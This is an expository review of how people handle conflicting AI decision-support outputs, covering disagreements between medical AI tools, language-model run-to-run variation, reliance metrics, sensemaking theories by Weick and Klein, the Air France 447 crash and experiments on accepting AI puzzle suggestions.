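# How people reconcile conflicting outputs from AI decision-support systems

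## Kinds of conflict and how people's responses are measured

AI decision-support systems give people a prediction, a score or a draft assessment and leave the decision to them. Anyone who uses these systems for long will encounter output conflicts, in which an AI output contradicts another output, an explanation, or the user's own judgement. People deal with these conflicts partly through sensemaking, which means building a plausible account of a surprising or ambiguous situation so that they can act.

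An emergency doctor might use two commercial AI tools to read an X-ray of an injured knee. If one tool flags fluid in the joint, a possible sign of an injury that the X-ray does not otherwise show, and the other flags nothing, the doctor has to decide whether to order another scan. Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2026), in *AI detection of knee joint effusion from radiographs*, ran two such tools, BoneView and RBfracture, on the same 123 X-rays, and the paper's counts imply that the tools disagreed on 30 of them. In 29 of the 30, RBfracture flagged fluid and BoneView did not. Radiologists who reviewed the images found fluid in 24 of those 29.

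Most of this disagreement came from different thresholds. Such software typically computes a score for each image and flags the image when the score passes a threshold, so a strict threshold gives few false alarms but many misses. BoneView raised no false alarms on the 54 knees without fluid but missed 40 of the 69 with fluid. RBfracture raised 5 false alarms and missed 17.

### Five kinds of conflict

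An AI tool's output can contradict another tool's output, the user's own judgement, or the same tool's output on another run. An output can also contradict itself, and two explanations of a single output can contradict each other.

Researchers have mostly studied the conflict between an AI output and the user's own judgement. This conflict is common. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments of ear images. Conflict can arise because one side has misread the image or because the two sides have different information. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* gives a hypothetical example in which a language model recommends more insulin based on data from a diabetic patient's glucose monitor. The patient's doctor advises against it because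 of recent episodes of low blood sugar that are not in the monitor data.

Disagreements between AI systems often result from developers' choices. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, point out that models have distinct strengths and biases because developers train them on different data with different algorithms. Errors can also be particular to a product. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on head scans from 3,902 patients, 176 of whom had bleeding in the skull. The products detected the bleeding in 61%, 64% and 90% of those 176 patients. One product placed 85 of its 110 false marks on the falx (the membrane between the halves of the brain) or the sinuses. Another placed only 7 of its 98 false marks there, and put 17 where the reviewers could find nothing to explain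 them.

Many models can have equal overall accuracy yet disagree on individual cases. This is called model multiplicity, and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) describes it as a frequent result of building decision-support systems. For their experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba grew a large set of decision trees, each from a random sample of the data and input features, and kept 30 to 36 that each got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right. Any two of these trees make 15 errors each, so on a yes-or-no question they can disagree on anywhere from none of the 50 cases, if they make the same errors, to 30, if their errors do not overlap. A user who knows only that both are "70% accurate" cannot tell how often they disagree. Such disagreement could have serious consequences in medicine. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*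 (2025) describes equally valid models that rate the same patient as low, medium and high risk, which would lead to monitoring, a hospital bed or intensive care respectively.

A single system can also give conflicting outputs for the same input. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent identical requests to language models five times a day, asking whether a manufacturer's documents met a requirement. One requirement called for at least two glucose meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In five same-day runs on this requirement, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The "Satisfied" run cited a precision study with ten meters, and the "Not satisfied" run cited a different study in the same document. Of 14 commercial deployments (each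 being one model accessed through one provider's service), 12 changed at least one label when the request was repeated.

Random sampling is the best-known cause. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software then draws one, so two runs can differ at an early word and reach opposite conclusions. Users can often set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software take the most probable fragment every time. This reduces variation but does not always remove it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero still changed its label on 4 of 70 requests through one route. The remaining variation can come from the server, where tiny rounding differences depend on which other requests are processed at the same time. When Suzuki ran an open model with software that removes this dependence, all 350 outputs matched exactly. Without it, the text varied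 on 58 of 70 requests and the label on 5.

How often a user would see such a reversal depends heavily on the task. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that models gave the same answer in all three runs on 92.3% to 100% of questions, depending on the model. Answers can vary more when the task is to extract the issues from a court judgment. For that task, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports an overlap score of 78.3% between two runs of one model, compared with 88.1% between two human experts.

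Conflicts between parts of one output are easier to overlook. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* describes a breast X-ray with cancer to which an AI gave a probability of only 0.087, although its heat map, which marks the regions that most affected the score, overlapped the tumour. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports five breasts with cancer whose overall scores were high enough to recall the patient, although five of the eight individual tumours scored too low. Such results come from separate calculations and need not match. The parts may also be based on different inputs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had a model judge the asking prices of used cars from photographs, from written specifications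 and from both together, and selected some cars for which the photographs and the specifications led to opposite verdicts.

Explanations can conflict even when the output is not in dispute. A feature attribution is an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to a model's output, and methods differ in what they count as a contribution. Suppose a model rejects a loan application if the applicant has either a low income or missed payments, and this applicant has both. One method removes one input at a time and checks whether the output changes. Removing either input leaves the rejection in place, so both score zero. A second method, which underlies the widely used tool SHAP, averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added, and gives each input half the credit. Both calculations are correct, but a loan officer who sees them side by side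 would conclude from the first that neither factor mattered and from the second that both mattered equally.

### Contradiction and ambiguity

A contradiction involves two signals that cannot both be true, whereas a single output is ambiguous if it permits several readings. For example, the knee tools could give doubtful or low-confidence results, which a doctor could take as "probably nothing" or as "look again". The cancer probability of 0.449 that the AI in the microcalcification study gave to another breast with cancer is similarly ambiguous. "Cannot determine" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the documents lack the information or that the model failed to find it.

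When an output is ambiguous, the person has to find out what it means, perhaps by asking where the cut-off lies. If two outputs contradict each other, the person needs to know which is wrong, or whether they measure slightly different things. In practice, one kind of conflict can turn into the other, depending on how people read a doubtful output. Huhtanen and colleagues counted every doubtful output as abnormal, so a doctor who read such outputs as normal could see a conflict between the tools where the researchers saw none, or see none where the researchers saw one.

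### Recording what people do

To study how people respond to a conflict, researchers need to know what a person thought before the advice arrived. In the judge-advisor design, the person answers, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Tsuchiya and Baba also asked for a confidence rating with both answers. Of the 22 reliance experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used a sequence of this kind. The alternative is to show the advice from the start, as Mishra and colleagues did with the used cars. That is closer to how many products work, but researchers can't tell whether the person changed their mind. However, people in the judge-advisor design may be more reluctant to drop an answer because they have just committed to it.

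Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures it with two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

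Imagine a person who works through 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI advisor and changes an answer only when the AI disagrees.

| Before the advice | Cases | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| AI right, person wrong | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 34 |

RAIR is 18/30, or 0.6, and RSR is 8/20, or 0.4. The person ends up getting 66% of the cases right, which is more than the 60% they would have gotten right alone but less than the AI's 70%.

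Both ratios leave out the first two rows because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, an observer cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, counts those cases. Under that convention, the person in the example overrelied in 22 of the 30 cases with wrong advice (73%), while Schemmer and colleagues' approach gives 12 of 20 (60%). The gap is wider for underreliance, at 12 of 70 (17%) against 12 of 30 (40%). Overreliance rates from two experiments are therefore hard to compare without checking which denominator each one used.

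RAIR and RSR leave out cases in which a person's first answer matches the AI's, so they can miss correct answers that become wrong. In the ear-image study, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after using the AI. In 33 of these, the first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so RAIR and RSR would miss them. A participant's RSR may also depend on very few cases. With the proportions in the example, a participant who judges 16 cases meets only about three in which their first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, so one decision changes their RSR by about a third.

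The ratios are harder to apply when two AI systems conflict. On a yes-or-no question, a person's initial answer already matches one of the two opposite outputs, so keeping that answer despite one system's output means agreeing with the other's. Researchers then have to specify which system, or which majority of systems, they are measuring reliance on.

### Why accuracy and agreement are not enough

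In the example, final accuracy in per cent equals 40 + 30 × RAIR + 20 × RSR, so people who would need opposite kinds of help can have the same accuracy. A stubborn person who keeps all 20 right answers but accepts only 6 of the 30 corrections ends at 66%, as does a deferential person who accepts 26 corrections but gives up all 20 right answers.

The person in the table switched in 60% of the conflicts where the AI was right (18 of 30) and 60% of those where it was wrong (12 of 20), so nothing in their record suggests that they could tell good advice from bad. Switching at random in 60% of conflicts would give the same 66% accuracy on average. They did better than they would have alone only because the AI was right more often than they were when the two disagreed. Always switching would have given 70%, and resolving every conflict correctly would have given 90%. Adding the two ratios gives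 a quick check. A sum of 1 means that the person switched equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, and only a sum above 1 suggests some ability to tell the difference.

In Mishra and colleagues' study, 240 participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right in 61.8% of cases, while those who also saw its separate verdicts based on the photograph and the specifications, with explanations, were right in 66.9%. The fuller display improved accuracy, but mostly it made participants more willing to agree with the AI. They followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

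Accuracy can also rise while people handle most conflicts poorly. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) tested more than 300 medical professionals. AI advice raised average accuracy by 2 percentage points, but their measure of appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. Participants underused the AI more often than they overused it.

Counting how often people agree with the AI does not solve the problem. The person in the example agrees with it in 80 of 100 final answers, but had already chosen the same answer in 50 of those cases before seeing its advice. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, reports agreement as high as 81% in studies with 330 clinicians, while the AI's effect on decision quality varied a good deal between specialties.

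Asking people how much they trust a system measures their attitude, which can differ from how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust one highly because it tends to confirm what they already think. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), and accounted for about 18% of the variation between them. Participants who used the underlying evidence more also tended to report lower reliance, so a questionnaire score that looks like distrust may partly reflect a habit of checking.

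## How people build an explanation of contradictory signals

None of these measures records how a person explained a conflict to themselves. A doctor who rejects an alert because "that tool overreacts to elderly patients" gets the same score as one who never thought about it. Two theories describe how people arrive at such explanations. Karl Weick developed one from the late 1960s onwards to explain how people in organisations cope with confusing events. Gary Klein and colleagues developed the other in the 2000s, drawing on interviews with soldiers, nurses and fire commanders.

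### Weick's theory

Most of the time people act on expectations that turn out to be right, so they don't need to explain anything. In Weick's theory, sensemaking starts when something interrupts this, typically ambiguity (too many interpretations) or uncertainty (no interpretation the person can rely on). Two AI tools that contradict each other usually produce ambiguity, because each output supports a different interpretation of the case. A high risk score for a patient who looks well may produce uncertainty if the doctor can't think of any reason for it.

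People then go through a cycle of enactment, selection and retention. In enactment, they act, and their actions create part of the situation they have to interpret. They select one interpretation and retain it, and it shapes what they notice next time. For example, a nurse who doubts an alert might take the patient's blood pressure again, decide that the cuff was loose the first time, and from then on suspect the cuff whenever the alert appears. Weick (2020) describes the same process as a movement from a flux of events to hunches, words and actions, which feed back into the flux.

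Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, points out that the actions people need to take to understand a crisis often make it worse. For example, an operator who switches off a pump to check whether an alarm is genuine may cause the fault that the alarm signals.

Weick, in *Sensemaking in Organizations*, the 1995 book that made the theory widely known, lists seven properties of sensemaking:

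- It is grounded in identity. People interpret events from a role, such as "the doctor responsible for this patient".
- It is retrospective. People work out what they have been doing by looking back at it.
- It is enactive, in the sense just described.
- It is social. Even someone who is thinking alone takes account of what others say and expect.
- It is ongoing, because new events keep arriving before people have finished with the old ones.
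- It relies on extracted cues, which are a few details that people pick out and build on.
- Plausibility drives it more than accuracy does.

Weick's argument for the last property is partly practical. *Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024) quotes him as saying that "it is almost impossible to tell, at the time of perception" whether a perception will prove accurate. People who have to act therefore settle for an explanation that is coherent enough to act on. They can correct it if they get quick feedback. But a doctor who ignores a risk score may not learn for weeks whether the score was right, so a plausible but false explanation can last a long time.

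Prochaska and colleagues studied how such explanations spread in about 1,000 tweets on rumours from the 2020 and 2022 US elections. In 2020, voters in Maricopa County, Arizona, noticed that ink from Sharpie pens bled through their ballots, and many people online concluded that somebody was trying to invalidate conservative votes. Officials had designed the ballots for those pens, and the bleeding did not affect the count. The voters had seen the ink correctly but explained it wrongly, and the explanation that spread fitted a story of fraud many of them already believed.

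### The data/frame theory

Klein and colleagues start with the individual, who selects and interprets information through a frame, which can be a story, map, script or set of expectations. The frame determines what the person counts as data, and the data in turn lead the person to extend, doubt or replace the frame. *How Experts Sensemake*, an article on the business blog Commoncog, quotes an example from Klein and colleagues' 2007 paper. During a desert exercise, a young sergeant saw an enemy tank take cover and reported one tank. A brigadier general watching the same desert knew that tanks seldom operate alone, so he searched the places where others were likely to be. He found the rest of a tank company and then its supply and command post.

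People build their first frame from one or two striking details, which the theory calls anchors, and rarely use more than three or four. *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), divides what they do next into six activities: elaborating, questioning, preserving, comparing, seeking a frame and reframing.

Suppose a doctor has two tools that estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate within a day. For a woman who had a hip operation two days ago, tool A gives a low risk and tool B a high one. The doctor's initial frame is that she is recovering normally. The doctor elaborates this frame by adding details that fit it, such as the clean wound, this morning's unremarkable blood tests and tool A's low score.

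Tool B's score does not fit the frame that the patient is recovering normally, so the doctor may question that frame. The doctor may also question the score, by checking whether its inputs are recent and belong to the right patient.

The doctor can also preserve the frame by explaining the score away, for example by arguing that Tool B overreacts to anyone who has just had surgery. Sieck and colleagues call this a knowledge shield, an argument that lets a person keep a frame despite contrary evidence. The argument may be true, and preserving a frame is a mistake only if the frame is wrong. The doctor can't judge whether the frame is wrong by how convincing the argument feels.

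A more careful doctor would compare this explanation with another, such as an early infection, and look for evidence that would distinguish them. Low blood pressure or high blood lactate would make infection more likely. C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, would not help much because it rises after any major operation.

Suppose both are normal, but the patient is hard to wake. Neither frame explains that, so the doctor has to look for new anchors and another frame. The drug chart shows that the night team doubled her morphine.

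Reframing changes what the earlier details mean. The doctor now sees the slow breathing that looked like restful sleep as a symptom of too much morphine. The conflict between the tools also makes sense if tool A relies on the morning's blood tests and tool B on the nurses' hourly records of breathing and alertness. The doctor's goal changes from ruling out an infection to counteracting the drug.

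People do not have to follow this order, and they can stop at any activity. If the doctor had stopped at "tool B overreacts", the case would have been recorded as a rejected alert, and nobody would have learned that the two tools were measuring different things.

### Fixation on a frame

Holding on to a frame for too long is called fixation, and according to the theory it happens for two reasons. A person committed to a frame looks for information that the frame makes relevant, and most of what they find will be consistent with it. People also find it hard to use a detail as an anchor for one frame when it already anchors another. Commoncog quotes Klein and colleagues on a study of intelligence analysts. If the first articles the analysts read were misleading, their whole analysis often went wrong, because their later searches followed from those articles. By the same logic, the order in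 which the doctor sees tool A's and tool B's scores could matter.

A neonatal intensive care nurse told Klein's team about a case in which the instruments conflicted with her own judgement. At 2:30 pm, a premature baby she knew well was limp and barely responded to her mother. The monitors, the blood pressure and that morning's laboratory results were all fine. At about 4:00 the nurse found undigested food in the baby's stomach and thought it might not have settled because the mother had been holding her. By 5:00 the baby was grey and her breathing was stopping more often. Staff gave her suppositories in case she was constipated, which reduced the swelling of her abdomen but not the other signs. New laboratory tests then confirmed an infection.

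The nurse noticed early that something was wrong, but for a while she and her colleagues also found harmless explanations for individual signs. Her account shows how someone can keep one frame while building another. However, she gave it after she knew the diagnosis, and people who know how a case ended tend to remember the details that fit the outcome.

Experts have some protection against fixation. Doctors may learn to group diseases that share the same symptoms, even if textbooks put them in different chapters, and work through the group before settling on a diagnosis. Commoncog notes that this works less well in fields such as business, where the list of possible explanations keeps changing.

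### The US Army studies

Sieck and colleagues tested parts of the theory on specialists in information operations, the military work of influencing what other people believe and decide. In the first year of the project, they presented six experts and six novices with 11 to 17 reports based on real events in Bosnia, one at a time, and recorded how the participants interpreted each one. Experts made more connections between reports and questioned the quality of the information more often, while novices were more likely to dismiss important reports as noise.

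The team later reanalysed the comments of 11 participants, five of them experts. Both groups mostly elaborated their frames, which accounted for 64% of the experts' sensemaking statements and 61% of the novices'. Questioning made up 32% and 37%, and comparing frames 5% and 2%. These differences were not significant, which is consistent with the theory's claim that experts and novices reason by the same activities but differ in what they know. However, with only 11 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The team also concluded that experts work out what is going on before deciding what to do, whereas novices mix the two, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.101).

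A later experiment had 60 participants: 20 laypeople, 23 novices who had almost finished their training, and 17 people with field experience. Colleagues had nominated only four of the 17 as experts, and several participants remarked that the field was too new to have experts. Everyone read about an Afghan governor whose loyalties were unclear. He supported the new government, had no record of drug trafficking or building militias, and had no known ties to enemies of the US in the past ten years. But he had met with such enemies more than once, had left town for two or three weeks, and gave an evasive answer when an American officer asked him about the meetings. Participants rated how confident they were that they understood the situation, then thought aloud about it.

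| | Laypeople (20) | Novices (23) | Field experience (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence (0–100) | 53.2 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| Average number of hypotheses | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Questioned the evidence against the governor | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Said that they should suspend judgement | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| Mentioned Afghan culture | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| Considered that he was being pragmatic | 5% | 0% | 12% |

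The scenario came from a real case, in which the governor turned out to be trying to improve relations between rival groups. The last row comes closest to that answer and represents three of the 60 people, two of whom had field experience. Training without experience may have narrowed people's thinking, since only 17% of novices considered that the governor might be on the American side, compared with 50% of laypeople and 47% of people with field experience.

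The clearest result on anomalies came from a second scenario read by the same 60 people. In Kosovo, US forces were escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. As the forces cut the escort from two armoured vehicles to one and then to none, daily passengers fell from between 60 and 80 to 10. The researchers counted how many participants asked why the students had stopped riding, and how many asked whether somebody else was making the decision for them. Based on the reported percentages, five of the 17 people with field experience and three of the 43 without asked each question. Two of the four nominated experts asked each one.

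These were good questions, because the students' mothers were keeping them at home. But only three participants thought of the family as a possible reason, and those with field experience were no more likely to do so than the others. The study therefore supports the claim that experience helps people ask about an anomaly, though the numbers are small, but it gives no evidence that experience helped them explain this one. Sieck and colleagues call their evidence on whether experts are less prone to fixation "quite mixed". Experienced participants considered more hypotheses than novices, but they were also more confident in situations that were meant to be confusing.

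### How other people supply or break an explanation

The major who dealt with the real governor reached the right explanation with help from others. Most of his American colleagues assumed that the governor was hostile. The major at first thought that the governor did not realise how the meetings looked, but moved towards his colleagues' view after a second report of a meeting. In August a junior officer from another unit spoke to the governor, who indicated that he would go on meeting everyone with a stake in the region. This was essentially the correct explanation, but the major gave it little weight because it came from a junior officer. He accepted it later that month, after he and a senior leader whose expertise he trusted had met the governor themselves.

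In *The social forming of professionals’ adaptive performance*, Kaffka, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2024) add this kind of influence to the data/frame theory using two concepts from organisational research. Sensedemanding means asking others for information or checking one's interpretation against theirs. Sensebreaking means that somebody else rejects or disrupts a person's interpretation, for example by pointing to a different detail or challenging an underlying assumption. In the hip patient's case, the doctor might ask a nurse whether she seems worse than yesterday, and the nurse might reply, "She isn't sleeping, I can't wake her." Kaffka and colleagues also count consulting a book or a search engine as sensedemanding, so asking a second AI tool could qualify too.

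Kaffka and colleagues draw on 20 interviews and one observed shift in a Dutch intensive care unit. During the shift, a nurse and a father were changing his six-month-old daughter's nappy when he remarked that her dose of a painkiller was over 400, and that 100 to 200 was normal for an adult. The nurse said she hadn't known that, began a sentence about what was normal, and broke off. She then told the father how important he was to his daughter and asked whether the parents were going to have lunch. Kaffka and colleagues interpret this as the father breaking the nurse's frame and the nurse then skilfully shifting his attention away from his worries. They do not mention anyone checking the dose. The exchange could also illustrate how a person notices an anomaly, questions their frame for a few seconds and then drops the matter.

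Objects can also hold part of an explanation. Attfield, Fields and Baber, in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, describe a military exercise in which analysts identified enemy units from intercepted radio messages. An analyst compared each message with printed tables of radio types and call signs and crossed out the entries that could not have produced it. The tables partly served as the frame that, in Klein's theory, is in the analyst's head. Attfield and colleagues also argue that people usually apply several frames at once, and that the theory does not account enough for goals and values. For example, two doctors might agree on what a pair of risk scores means but act differently because one worries more about missing an infection and the other about unnecessary treatment.

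### Air France flight 447

Contradictory signals can arrive too fast for anyone to work through them. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct the last four and a half minutes of the flight.

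At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed shown on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The copilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The stall warning came on at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot kept pulling the nose up, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned the warning.

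The BEA thinks the pilot may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. The noise of the air and the shaking of the aircraft could have suggested this, and an arrow on his display indicated that the speed was increasing. About 50 seconds after the stall warning began, he said, "I have the impression we have speed", and reduced the thrust to idle. He also had some reasons to doubt the warning. It had sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected. The flight director, which displays steering guidance, indicated that he should raise the nose. Many pilots also believed that this type of aircraft could not stall, and he may not have realised that it had switched to a mode without stall protection.

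If BEA is right about this, the copilot preserved a false frame by discounting the signal that contradicted it. But the report leaves room for other explanations. Another alarm was also sounding, and the crew may never have taken in the stall warning. The copilot also didn't act consistently on one belief. He applied maximum thrust at one point, which fits a stall, and reduced it at another, which fits excessive speed. His actions look more like those of someone with no workable frame than those of someone fixated on a false one.

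The crew's own actions then made the evidence more confusing, as we would expect from Weick's account of enactment. As the stall deepened, the speed readings became invalid and the warning stopped. When the copilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A crew that did not know why could have thought that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

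Asking for help did not work either. The other copilot called the captain repeatedly, and he returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The copilots told him that they had lost control and "tried everything". BEA concludes that he needed to question them to understand the sequence of events, but that the urgency of the situation prevented this.

### What could prove the theories wrong

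For Weick, sensemaking is social even when a person is alone, and people often explain an action after taking it, partly to justify it to others. Klein puts more emphasis on the individual and on the future. *Schools of sense-making* quotes a definition of his in which people try to understand connections "in order to anticipate their trajectories and act effectively". Weick's theory fits better if the doctor sends the hip patient home and only then concludes that tool B overreacts. Klein's fits better if the doctor predicts that the patient will be fully awake by noon and goes back to check.

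A common objection is that such theories can fit any outcome. Psych Safety's *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, a summary of a 2005 paper by Weick and colleagues, says that sensemaking "explains much after the fact and predicts less before it". On Flight 447, for example, the copilot's behaviour can count as preserving a frame or as seeking one, and lowering the nose at once would have counted as reframing. The six activities cover nearly everything a person could do with a surprising signal, so listing them cannot predict which one the person will choose. *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective*, a review published online in 2014, found that only a handful of researchers had engaged critically with the theory that grew out of Weick's work.

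The objection is weaker against some of the more specific claims. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, say that their theory yields testable hypotheses, and several are easy to state for conflicting outputs. If early anchors shape the frame, people who see the low score first should end up less worried than people who see the same two scores in the opposite order. Finding that order made no difference would count against the claim. If people use at most four anchors, people given ten relevant facts should not produce explanations that depend on all ten. Experiments can also test what people do after an AI output breaks their frame, provided the researchers define each activity before seeing the participants' answers.

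Weick's claim about plausibility can also be tested. Researchers could show people two conflicting scores and give half of them a plausible but incorrect reason for the conflict. If people settle for plausibility, those who get the reason should check the case less often than those who don't. If they check just as often, the desire for accuracy is stronger than Weick suggests. His emphasis on retrospect and justification implies that people should be quicker to explain away a later contradictory score if they have announced their decision to colleagues than if they have kept it to themselves.

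The theory's boldest prediction is that experts do better when they commit to a frame early and watch for violations than when they keep an open mind. Commoncog says that a single expert who works by keeping an open mind would refute the theory, but then advises readers who find one to check whether that person is really a top performer, which lets them dismiss any counterexample as not expert enough. In the governor study, most participants with field experience said that they should suspend judgement, which seems to count against the prediction. But most novices said the same, and the two raters who coded these statements agreed on only 56% of cases, so the study does not settle the question. A fairer test would select experts by their past accuracy, before anyone knew how they reasoned, and then compare the results of those who commit early with those of experts who wait.

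## What people do when an AI output contradicts their own understanding

Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, used number puzzles to test how a person's frame, or understanding of a situation, affects their decisions. They made the frame succeed or fail just before an AI output contradicted it. They then sorted people's reactions into four types, using a distinction from a field study of hospital radiologists.

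The responses differ in whether people accept the output and whether they first try to understand it. In the earlier example of the hip patient, the doctor might dismiss the high risk score at once because the patient looks well, which is an unengaged refusal. If the doctor checks the score's inputs, finds nothing to justify the score and keeps the original view, the refusal is engaged. Ordering tests only because the score is high is an unengaged acceptance. In an engaged acceptance, the doctor looks for a reason for the score, notices that the patient is breathing slowly, and changes their mind.

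Thinking through a contradictory AI output takes time. A doctor who dismisses a false alarm at a glance saves that time and does no harm, but would have dismissed a true alarm just as quickly.

### After an unexpected failure

In their first study, di Prisco and Dello Russo recruited employed graduates online and gave them four number sequences to complete. The first two had easy solutions in which the numbers kept rising, and everyone learned that they had solved them. The same reasoning worked for the third, but the researchers told about half the participants that their answer was wrong, whatever they had written. They did this to break the frame that participants had just built.

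The fourth puzzle was 4, 12, ?, 28, ?. Adding 8 each time gives 20 and 36. Some participants could click a button to see a suggestion from an AI tool, which the researchers described as 70% accurate in earlier tests. The tool suggested 40 and 36, which would make the sequence rise to 40 and then fall to 28. These numbers do follow a rule, because the first and last add up to 40, as do the second and fourth, but people who expect the numbers to rise are unlikely to look for it.

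The final sample had 193 people, 93 of whom saw the AI's suggestion. They spent an average of 110 seconds on the fourth puzzle, compared with 69 seconds for those who saw no suggestion. People who were told that their third answer was wrong averaged 108 seconds, and those told that it was right averaged 66. The average was 124 seconds for people who were told they were wrong and saw the suggestion, and 46 for people who were told they were right and saw no suggestion.

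The comparison between people with and without the suggestion is weaker than it looks because the researchers excluded another 39 people who could have opened the suggestion but never did. They found no differences in personality, attitudes or background between those 39 and the people who looked, but people who click for help may still be slower for other reasons. Excluding the 39 also makes unengaged refusal look rarer than it was, since they refused the AI's suggestion without reading it.

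*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, found that people who took longer after the advice were more likely to change their answer. But part of that time went into deciding how far to move a slider, so the delay was partly a result of the change and does not necessarily indicate more careful thought.

The odds ratios that di Prisco and Dello Russo report imply the following counts for the 93 people who saw the suggestion.

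| Response | Told that their third answer was right (41) | Told that it was wrong (52) |
|---|---|---|
| Unengaged refusal | 22 (54%) | 9 (17%) |
| Engaged refusal | 12 (29%) | 23 (44%) |
| Unengaged acceptance | 6 (15%) | 18 (35%) |
| Engaged acceptance | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |

When the frame was intact, 22 people gave an unengaged refusal and 19 did not, compared with 9 and 43 after the frame had failed. The odds of an unengaged refusal were therefore 5.5 times as high with the frame intact, although the percentage of people who refused this way was only about three times as high (54% against 17%). The odds of accepting the suggestion were 3.0 times as high after the frame had failed, with 38% accepting instead of 17%. The 95% confidence interval for that second odds ratio runs from 1.1 to 8.1, so the true effect could be anything from slight to very large.

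The failure seems to have led more people to work on the suggestion before rejecting it, and more to accept it without being able to explain it. Only three people accepted it and could give a reason.

However, the researchers measured engagement differently for people who refused the suggestion and people who accepted it. They counted a refusal as engaged if the person reported spending a considerable time trying to understand the suggestion, but an acceptance as engaged only if the person could explain the answer. If two people each spent two minutes looking for a rule and found none, only the one who refused would count as engaged. The table therefore cannot show how many of the 24 unengaged acceptors had tried to understand the suggestion.

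### Explaining the AI instead of solving the puzzle

For their second study, di Prisco and Dello Russo asked 50 management students to think aloud while solving the same puzzles over a video call. This time, the AI's suggestion appeared automatically. Two people coded each transcript and timed how long the student spent on each activity, such as looking for a solution alone or trying to explain the AI's answer.

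Students who had been told that their third answer was wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's answer, compared with 41 seconds for students who had not. None of the other activities differed significantly between the groups. Seven of the 25 students who had been told they were wrong accepted the AI's answer, compared with four of the 25 who had not. That difference is too small to show much by itself, but it is in the same direction as the first study's result.

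The transcripts also include six cases of unengaged acceptance, in which students accepted the answer without an explanation. Five of these students had looked for an explanation. The sixth accepted the answer immediately, having assumed that the fourth puzzle would be harder than the third and that the AI would improve the odds.

In 7 of the 11 acceptances, after seeing the AI's suggestion, the students spent all their remaining time trying to make sense of it instead of looking for their own solution. Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting". Two of the students found an explanation, and the other five submitted the AI's answer without one. One student described becoming "obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution".

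In Klein's data/frame theory, a person who reframes gives up one account of a situation and looks for a better one. A student who pivots instead switches problems, from finding which numbers complete the sequence to explaining why 40 is correct, and no longer considers that 40 might be wrong. Other researchers had argued that people examine new information more critically after their account has failed, but these students examined it mostly to find reasons to believe it.

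Part of the link between pivoting and acceptance follows from how the researchers define pivoting. A student who submits a different answer must have spent some time finding it, so pivoting nearly always ends in acceptance. Students were also competing for vouchers in a lottery, and their chances fell if they couldn't explain their answers, so anyone who thought the AI was probably right had a good reason to search for its rule. This incentive doesn't explain why five students submitted an answer they couldn't justify, though, since an easy alternative with an obvious justification was available.

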